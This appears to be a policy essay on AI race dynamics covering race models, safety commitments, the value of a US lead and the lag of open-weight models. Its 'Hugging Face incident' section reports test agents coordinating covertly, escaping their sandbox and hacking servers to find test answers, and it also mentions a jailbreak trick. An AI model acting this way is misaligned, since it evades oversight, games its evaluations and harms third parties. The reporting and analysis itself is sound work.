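Advocates of permissive regulation can fairly cite the top row, where a rule gives up real benefits because AI is not very dangerous and precautions are slow. However, the model counts only benefits to the companies in the race. When Han and colleagues let a setback spread, it spread only to other racers. Counting the harm to the public would make a rule worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

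The boundaries also move if precautions slow companies down only slightly. Astral Codex Ten estimated that current and likely American safety rules would use about 2% of training compute. If skipping such precautions made a company only 2% faster, the middle zone would stretch from a risk of about 2% to about 67%. A rule that slows companies so little is therefore worth having even if the danger is fairly small, but companies would still be tempted to break it.

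Regulators may not know the risk well enough to tell which zone they are in. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed letting companies choose whether to promise to be safe, and punishing only those that break the promise. A company that openly refuses can keep taking risks, but its competitors know this and are free to take risks too. In their simulations, this avoided the harm that blanket punishment did in low-risk races, and produced more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone. The approach depends on someone punishing companies that break their promise. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties.

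### Slowing down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two companies that each want to stop if the other does.

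If each company can immediately see when the other stops, neither will continue past a certain point, because each knows that its own decision to stop will persuade the other to stop too. But if they find out slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain. A company also has no reason to stop if it thinks its rival is probably reckless and will never stop. When companies only moderately trust each other, better monitoring can backfire, because a company that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first.

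*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can slow down and speed up as often as they like while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the best AI model gets ahead of that research. If the danger is small, both companies race. If it is large, the leader stops to let safety research catch up, since a disaster would end its own profits too. At levels of danger in between, racing and pacing (holding back so that safety research can keep up) are both stable, and each company does whatever it expects the other to do. Pacing becomes harder when companies can keep new AI models secret, because one could build up a lead before the other could respond. Companies do keep models to themselves for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch.

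Knowing more about rivals can make AI developers more or less careful, depending on whether they can respond to each other's choices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can only push it to take fewer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to one another's moves, so each can reward the other's restraint. Real companies can also respond to each other, which is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect unreleased models.

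*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that when the winner gains enough, players race as if the danger didn't exist, however large it is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that companies may race towards AI they expect to do more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This assumes that dropping out wouldn't make the others more careful.

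There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or a step and a half unsafely, and unsafe moves raised the chance of losing the winnings at the end. The researchers set the maximum chance at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A player's general taste for risk didn't predict unsafe choices either.

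Players were considerably more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Being ahead made players more careful in some circumstances, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the findings should be replicated before anyone relies on them. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would harm both sides.

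Askell and colleagues listed five things that make cooperation on safety more likely:

- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating on the others.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Most AI leaders now say they believe in the last of these. The third is the obstacle for Amodei and Hassabis, because a company that slows down alone could lose customers, staff and investors.

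### The race inside the United States

American companies are usually closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 came out three weeks apart in 2025 and scored within three points of each other on Epoch AI's index. The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* can show why this matters. Suppose that a company taking every precaution would finish 12 months later than a company taking none. A lead of M months is then worth M/12, and the leader can afford a safety level of

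s = M / (12 × e)

Suppose that the leading American company is two months ahead of an American rival with an enmity of 0.5, and seven months ahead of a Chinese one with an enmity of 1. If the Chinese company were its only competitor, it could choose a safety level of 0.58. Competition with the American rival limits it to 0.33, so the domestic race reduces safety below the level that the lead over China would allow.

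A rule that binds both American companies can recover the safety lost to competition between them. If both must work at a safety level of 0.58, neither gains on the other, and the leader is still just far enough ahead to deter the Chinese company. Above that level, the Chinese company could win by taking fewer precautions. A domestic rule therefore removes the danger from the race between the American companies but not from the race with the Chinese company.

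These numbers are illustrative. If the American companies cared little about losing to each other, with an enmity of 0.2, the race with China would limit safety more than the race between them, and the rule would add nothing. If safety research found ways to take every precaution in six months instead of 12, the same leads would allow twice as much safety. The formula also treats each side's capability as fixed, so it leaves out drafting, which would make slowing down less of a disadvantage.

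Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the domestic race in more detail. Gan's three American companies, or labs, start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The starting assumptions, that at full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan worked out what would happen under other conditions:

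| Condition | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, with no prize for being early | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

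Racing labs go so fast because each of them demands a great deal of safety in return for waiting. Gan calls the least reduction in danger that would make a lab accept another month's delay its hurdle, and for a racing lab it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, 0.25%. The first part is N times r because each of the three labs bears only a third of the danger its speed creates. The second part comes from competition for the market. It depends on how much a month's head start improves a lab's chance of winning (κ, 7.5%) and on the winner's share of the industry's value (π, one half). The total is 8.25% a month. Under a common rule, labs would accept a delay that reduced the danger by only 0.25% a month, because slowing together doesn't change who wins.

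Gan chose the value of κ so that the model would reproduce the assumed racing speed, so the large role of the contest partly follows from that choice. If the model starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. The model also leaves out foreign rivals. The ideal common rule would take 51 extra months, and nobody estimates the American lead over China to be nearly that long. Even a one-year delay is longer than most estimates of the lead, so China could overtake the United States before the delay ended if it kept developing at its usual speed.

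Forcing labs to spend more on safety helps less than it seems to, because they respond by racing faster. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety work rose from 5% of compute to 25%, the labs took compute away from customers and raised capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which covers safety controls but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

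If every lab published its research at once, none could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without that rule. But Chinese labs would receive the same research, so slowing the domestic race this way would lose the country much of its lead.

Models differ on what happens if one company slows down alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down by less than the first company, and if the change is small they may not slow at all or may even speed up, depending on the size of the prize. Both papers favour industry-wide rules. Companies could also agree to slow down together, though they might need relief from antitrust law.

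In both models, the race is safer with fewer competitors, which suits the largest companies. As UChicago Harris points out, a company may call for common rules to relieve the pressure on itself rather than out of concern for the public, though the rules might still be good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also warn that less compute does not always mean less danger. When there are only a few companies, giving each more resources can make AI safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety. A limit on compute might therefore work better in an industry with many companies than in one with few.

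Governments face the same choice as companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures if it thinks others aren't doing the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that people who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that they overestimate the prize and overlook how much one country's racing pushes the other to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Even if that is right, a domestic rule can't bring about a moratorium by itself, because it doesn't assure one government that the other will hold back.

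### Anthropic's broken promise

The clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments comes from Anthropic. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the promise with a more flexible set of goals. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company "didn't really feel" that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, which quotes the interview, calls this a "spurious justification" for giving up a central part of the company's approach to safety.

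Anthropic argues in its new safety policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company will no longer pause if it believes that it isn't ahead of its competitors. This is very close to what *Racing to the Precipice* predicts, where a company can take precautions only by giving up some of its lead, so a company with no lead takes none. If several companies were level and each thought another was ahead, a policy like this would not make any of them pause.

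Anthropic may have had other motives. On the day it announced the change, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was threatening to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic loosened its limits on military use. CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it wasn't clear whether the change was connected to Hegseth's threat. A source told CNN that it wasn't, according to Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic*. Blaming competitors is also convenient for a company that wants to go faster. Still, the admission embarrassed a firm that had built its reputation on safety, and Anthropic also blamed the lack of federal rules, which would have bound its competitors too.

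Other companies have moved in the same direction. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review found in July that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The race models predict a retreat across the industry, but it could also have other causes. Companies may have found some protocols useless, or relaxed them because the government had stopped asking for them.

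### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that competition can also improve safety through a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and its competitors copy it to keep up. The main example is hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In terms of the models, safety becomes a way of winning, so a company that gives up speed for it gets something in return.

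The account comes from the head of a company that benefits from being seen as the responsible one, and the essay doesn't say which practices spread this way. But in a recent example, Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. A critical reply on the blog thezvi calls this an excellent step but adds that neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly to protect its trade secrets.

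Anthropic's record also counts against the idea. It hoped the 2023 policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, but when it dropped the promise to pause, it suggested that this hadn't worked, according to Duffy and Eadicicco. Perhaps companies readily copy practices that attract staff or customers, but not a promise to stop training, because keeping it could make them fall behind in the race.

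Amodei admits that there is a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence over others if it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be careful, and points out that a company can still race to the top from second place. Amodei concedes that the strategy still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. The size of that difference matters a great deal, because in this account it is the only safety benefit that Anthropic gets from being first instead of a close second.

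Customers, like recruits, can give AI developers a reason to make their models safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that buy access to an AI model and bear some of the cost when it fails. These companies will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally strengthens the developer's incentive to provide one. But this result concerns competition among the firms that use AI, so it is weak evidence about a race between the firms that develop it. Customers also pay only for the safety that protects them. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay for one that can't help a stranger build a biological weapon.

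## What a lead is worth

Racing makes AI less safe, so a country that races needs a benefit that justifies the risk. Supporters of an American lead usually say it would bring a stronger military, influence over the rules other countries adopt, protection from governments that use AI for repression, and time to make the technology safe. How much these benefits are worth depends on how long the lead lasts and what the leading country does with it.

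### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic made the fullest case for a lead in May 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two ways the competition with China could go.

In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. If an American company then releases a model that is as big an advance as Mythos Preview was in April 2026, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, security staff in democracies use the model to repair their networks. Other countries come to rely on American AI, so the United States and its allies have the most influence over the rules. Anthropic also expects Beijing to be more willing to cooperate on AI safety with a country it can't match.

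In the second version, Washington does little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI faster than America does and gets more out of slightly weaker technology. Its hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries, and cheap data centres from Huawei and Alibaba give China influence over much of the developing world.

The argument about repression deserves the most weight because that harm might be the hardest to undo. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI could do much of their work. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and monitor communications on a large scale in Xinjiang.

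Anthropic would profit from its recommendations, which include support for exports of American AI. But it doesn't ask for lighter safety rules, and it warns that a close race could make governments afraid to pass safety rules at all. So someone could accept Anthropic's whole case for a lead and still support mandatory testing.

CNAS, which unlike Anthropic has no models to sell, is also worried about Chinese AI. Its *Red Lines* (2026) finds that Chinese systems can already contribute to hacking operations, and that Beijing gains leverage over countries that depend on cheap Chinese models. But CNAS wants officials to judge these systems by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese system that can run a hacking campaign by itself is a threat even if an American system is better at it.

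This is a problem for the speed argument because a lead only delays the danger. If China is about seven months behind, a Chinese model will be able to do what the best American model does now in about seven months. The delay helps if defenders use it, as they sometimes do. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Those bugs will still be fixed when a rival's model arrives, so even a few months' lead was useful in this case.

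### A few months or a lasting advantage

People who talk about winning the AI race usually assume that the winner would gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, which is much more than a head start. It is a superiority so great that no rival could challenge it. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins makes sense only on that assumption.

The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, calls the present lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new model's abilities within weeks. Both may be right, since the delay depends on the weapon. Hackers can use a better model on the day they get it, while better drones also need factories, trained crews and tactics.

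The United States may be slower than China to make use of a new model. Kahl and Mitre point out in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that American security agencies don't get the latest models early and take a long time to buy anything, while China makes its technology companies work with the military. If the United States is slower, a month's lead is worth less to the Pentagon than it would be to the Chinese army.

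The best argument that a few months could prove decisive is that AI may speed up progress in everything else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow down. At ten times the normal pace, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress, and an army with weapons almost six years newer than its opponent's would have a large advantage.

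Even so, the follower would get there seven months later, unless the leader used the time to stop it. Arbel and Tokson argue that to win a lasting victory, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it so credibly that it submitted for good. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and didn't go to war to prolong it.

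Arbel and Tokson also doubt that recursive self-improvement would open such a wide gap, because they expect diminishing returns and limits set by hardware and electricity. They admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because the knowledge needed to make them is held in factories and by experienced staff. AI methods spread more easily. But the American lead depends heavily on compute, and therefore on those same chipmaking machines, so America's advantage in hardware may last much longer than its advantage in any particular model.

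CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines what would happen if one country built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. The country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military strength, and in some uses it might cost more than the alternatives. AGI could also weaken the country if people lost control of it or if it caused political turmoil at home. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which suggests that being second would not mean losing forever. A United States that fell behind could build on China's advances, as Chinese companies have built on American ones.

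### Inventing AI and using it

A country may gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model. Jeffrey Ding makes the general argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Klaassen and McDonald (2026) apply it to AI in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*. They argue that a model close to the frontier can greatly raise productivity in manufacturing, logistics, health care and finance if enough people use it. In China, 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. China employs about 105 million people in manufacturing, compared with 13 million in the United States, so it has far more factory work for AI to improve.

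Some of their evidence has the same weakness as the counts of industrial robots. The 18 fully automated port terminals they cite in China may not need a frontier model, and the number of hospitals doesn't show how much their doctors rely on the software. Still, their main point doesn't depend on these examples, and others who study the competition agree with it. QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a partial reprint of an article by Colin Kahl in *Foreign Affairs*, predicts that the United States may keep its lead in the most advanced AI services while China gets ahead in spreading cheaper models abroad and building AI into machines.

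Anthropic replies that adoption matters but intelligence matters most, because people adopt the models that can do more. The reply is stronger if models are improving quickly, since a model that nearly matches today's best may be far behind in a year. Widespread use also requires compute, and American companies control about 70% of the world's supply, compared with about 10% for Chinese companies, according to QOSHE's text of the article.

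Klaassen and McDonald also argue that safety rules would help the West compete. In a 2025 survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. People who distrust a technology resist using it, so Klaassen and McDonald want independent testing and a public say over how governments and companies use AI.

The difference in trust is probably real, even if some people in China are careful about what they tell pollsters. But Klaassen and McDonald don't show that rules create trust. Europe is the obvious place to check because its rules are the strictest in the West, but their adoption figure, 40% of firms, combines Europe and the United States.

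### What the other side might do

A sprint for a decisive advantage in AI could provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the likely result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the reasoning, a state that builds AI far more capable than people could use it to threaten its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome would leave its rivals worse off, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and the threat of sabotage may be enough to deter it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the possible methods, which are cyberattacks on data centres or, as an escalation, physical strikes on the chips and power supplies that training needs.

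It is unclear whether states would do this. Rendall and colleagues point out reasons to doubt it, including that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not work, and that both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack becomes more likely once it is obvious that a rival's AI is rapidly improving itself. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes much of the world's advanced chips.

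Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. *Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing because it slows both sides down, but argues that if companies protect their data centres well enough to prevent hacking and covert sabotage, a government that wants to stop a rival project can only use missiles. The strong security that a slowdown requires could therefore make deterrence more dangerous.

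The dangers of a lead depend on its size. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", in which it must act before it is too late. Bill Drexel argues in a CNAS report (2025) that nearly equal capabilities are also hazardous, because they would probably start a race to the bottom in norms. These warnings are compatible, since a country that is far behind is tempted to attack, while countries that are level are tempted to cut corners. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible, which addresses only the danger of cutting corners.

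Frelinger and Mueller (2026), who work with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, suggest caring less about who is first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They consider an all-out race itself a serious security risk for the United States. Their strategy is to make the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against an enemy's AI weapons. These measures would be useful whether a country is ahead or behind, so it would lose less if a rival overtook it.

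### Who would hold an American lead

The case for a democratic lead assumes that democratic institutions would control the AI. But Anthropic's argument about dictators applies to elected leaders too. If AI can replace the people who enforce a dictator's orders in Beijing, it can also replace the officials and soldiers a US president would need to defy a court or ignore an election. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. In Anthropic's better scenario, a small number of American companies have the strongest models and no foreign rival is within a year of them, so any check on their power would have to come from inside the United States.

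Recent evidence on those checks is mixed. Trump's remark about a strong and smart president, Hegseth's threat to Anthropic's contract and the sudden restriction of Fable 5 all suggest that the checks are weak. But several states have passed laws on frontier models even though the White House discourages them, and Americans can still sue a company, publish what they know about it, and vote its political allies out of office. People living under a Chinese lead would have much less protection.

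A lead is democratic to the extent that people outside the companies and the president's office can find out what the strongest models do and stop dangerous uses of them. Disclosure duties, outside testing and protection for employees who report violations help them do this. A politician who opposes these rules to keep democracies ahead makes the resulting lead less democratic.

In several models of the AI race, having fewer companies makes the race safer, but it also means that fewer people control a very powerful technology.

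### Time for safety, and the Hugging Face incident

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed using part of a lead for safety before Amodei did. He wrote in June 2024 that the United States could "cash in" some of its lead to get safety right and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China wouldn't attack first and that the US government would care enough about safety to use the lead for it. They see little sign of such concern under Trump.

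If a politician opposes every rule that would use up a month of the lead, because every month counts, the lead never provides any time for safety. Someone who argues this way can still say that a lead helps the military, but can't also count safety among its benefits.

The plan to use a lead for safety also depends on the leaders being careful. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the best evidence so far that leaders can be dangerous themselves. The company was testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, separate from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, without being told to by any person, turned a shared system for storing software into a message board, got onto the internet, and broke into OpenAI's own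 research infrastructure and Hugging Face's servers.

The models broke in to look for the test answers. Most already had the answers but assumed the marking also checked how they had found them. It didn't, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Some models had been rewarded for similar cheating during training, which may have made it more common.

OpenAI had chances to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using the message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on duty then decided there was no need to stop the test. The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.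 According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that one model's safety limits got in the way of its response, and defended itself with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The damage was small compared with the disasters that worry Amodei, and these accounts don't show that competition made the staff careless. But they undermine a claim in Amodei's September essay, quoted by Bauschard, that Chinese projects would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". By then, three of the leading American companies had reported that their models had broken into other people's systems.

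OpenAI deserves some credit for its response. It published a long account and delayed some of its training and the release of its Astra model. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it might sometimes have to pace the development of its capabilities. Outsiders might have learned much less from a Chinese company. Only three of China's 13 top AI developers had published any safety test results by 2025, according to Anthropic, which competes with them.

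### Weighing an accident against being overtaken

Applied to a slowdown that prevents accidents, the comparison of ΔP × V with H becomes a simple rule. A government should slow down if

fall in the probability of an accident × harm of the accident

is greater than

rise in the probability of being overtaken × harm of being overtaken.

Suppose a slowdown would reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point and raise the chance of being overtaken by five points. Slowing down would then be worth it only if an accident were more than five times as bad as being overtaken.

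These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either probability. The rule helps identify which disagreements matter. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Fall in accident risk | Rise in risk of being overtaken | How many times worse the accident must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 point | 5 points | 5 |
| Rivals depend heavily on drafting, so they slow down too | 1 point | 2 points | 2 |
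| The slowdown comes just as AI speeds up AI research | 1 point | 15 points | 15 |
| Safety researchers make very good use of the time | 5 points | 5 points | 1 |
| The rival is 10 points more likely to cause an accident | About 0.5 points | 5 points | About 10 |

The last row matters because an AI system that escapes human control could harm everyone, whoever built it. If slowing down makes a less careful country five percentage points likelier to take the lead, and that country is 10 points likelier to have an accident, the slowdown adds back half a point of accident risk (5% of 10). If that country were 20 points likelier to have an accident, the slowdown would add back a full point and would not reduce the overall risk.

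It is hard to say how much less careful China would be. Anthropic cites a test by CAISI in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, while American models obeyed 8%. But the test measures how well a model resists misuse, and a company whose models are easy to misuse could still keep control of them. The Chinese Communist Party also tolerates no independent centres of power, so it might be quick to shut down an AI system it couldn't control.

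The main argument for a halt is that a country gains nothing from AI it can't control. The rule can also account for this, by counting less harm from being overtaken. If any country that won the race had a 50% chance of losing control, the harm from being overtaken would be halved, and the accident in the starting example would need to be only two and a half times as bad.

People also mean very different things by these two harms. An accident could be another break-in at Hugging Face or human extinction. Being overtaken could mean that American companies lose customers for a few months or that a dictatorship dominates the world permanently. Whether someone wants to slow down can therefore depend on whether they are comparing extinction with lost sales or a break-in with permanent tyranny.

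Each comparison must account for how likely the worst outcome is. If only one in ten cases of being overtaken led to lasting domination, and the rest did little harm, slowing down in the starting example would be worthwhile even if an accident were just over half as bad as domination. The evidence that a lead of a few months rarely becomes permanent power therefore greatly affects the answer.

The simple rule treats the rival's behaviour as a probability, but the rival is making the same calculation. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and losing safely to the other state is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

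A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that the two states are level, and that a state is certain to win if it races while the other pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so when the winner takes everything (W = 1) pausing is worth 0.5 to each of them. Racing while the other pauses is worth

0.85 − 0.15 × C

which is less than 0.5 once C is above about 2.3. If the winner's advantage is only 0.7, pausing together is worth 0.65 and C has to be above only about 1.3. So the less a lead is worth, the easier it is for both states to hold back.

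In the full model, the outcome also depends on how far ahead the leader is and how uncertain the technology is. If the states are close and don't fear a catastrophe enough, both race. If they fear it more, each may be willing to pause, but only if it trusts the other to do the same. If they fear it more still, both pause even without that trust. In another case, the leader fears a catastrophe enough to pause, but the follower sees a chance to overtake and keeps going, as opponents of a unilateral slowdown expect China to do.

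*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* found that players may race no matter how great the danger, and it explains why by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike survives, so the worse a war would be, the larger the gain it would need to justify attacking. In the AI race, holding back does nothing to prevent the disaster, because the rival will go ahead anyway.

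This conclusion depends on whether each additional developer adds danger. If one reckless developer is as dangerous as two, a country gains no safety by slowing down alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported in the same summer that their models had hacked real systems, which suggests that each developer adds some risk. If so, slowing any one of them makes the world a little safer even if the others carry on.

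## Whether speed protects against malicious actors

Criminals, terrorists and hacking groups don't need to lead in AI development, because they use models that others have built. Dangerous abilities tend to reach them in steps. A company trains a frontier model that can do something new, such as write working attacks on software, and may give network defenders early access. Some months later, a developer releases an open-weight model that matches it. Almost anyone can then use the ability, and the developer can't take the model back.

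Everyone else has those months to prepare. Software companies can repair flaws, banks can change their encryption, and firms that make DNA to order can start checking whether a customer wants part of a dangerous virus. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks governments should focus on using these intervals well, because they can't keep an ability out of the wrong hands forever. Each level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year, so a permanent ban would mean policing more and more people. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, limiting nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI models are harder to control because they are files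 that anyone can copy.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. Adaptive measures avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In the case of an engineered virus, a DNA company could refuse the order, a vaccine could protect people, and hospitals could treat those who fell ill. The paper recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on models, which become less practical as the number of developers grows.

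### How many months there are

The newest estimate for hacking, from Epoch AI in October 2026, is that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind. The lag in general ability is shorter, averaging four months since January, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute based its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute trusts the second result less because it had only a few simulated networks. None had staff defending them, so a real, well-defended network would be harder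 to break into.

Open models are also cheap and hard to control. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers asked again a few times. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but it permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights.

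Open models' average lag may not apply to the next ability. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI judged Anthropic's Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3's failure to take control of Chrome in July suggests that open models might take longer than usual to match a jump like that.

### Whether a faster frontier leaves more time

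The case for speed is that defenders need the strongest tools first. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They argued in their letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), that AI was already helping to fix "weaknesses that have accumulated for years". Several signatories sell the AI that would do the fixing, but they still have a point, because a defender whose model is weaker than the attacker's will miss flaws the attacker can find.

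But going faster helps defenders only if it gives them more time before criminals catch up. Suppose American companies would normally reach an ability in month 0 and open-weight models would match it in month 6. If the Americans speed up and get there four months sooner, the result depends on how much the open-weight developers gain by drafting:

- If they gain nothing, they still arrive in month 6, and defenders have ten months to prepare.
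- If they depend on it entirely, they arrive four months sooner too. Defenders have six months, as before, and criminals get the ability in month 2.
- If half of the speed-up passes to them, defenders have eight months and criminals get the ability in month 4.

If the leader reaches a capability x months sooner and a share d of that speedup passes to followers, the gap between them grows by (1 − d)x months and the danger arrives dx months earlier.

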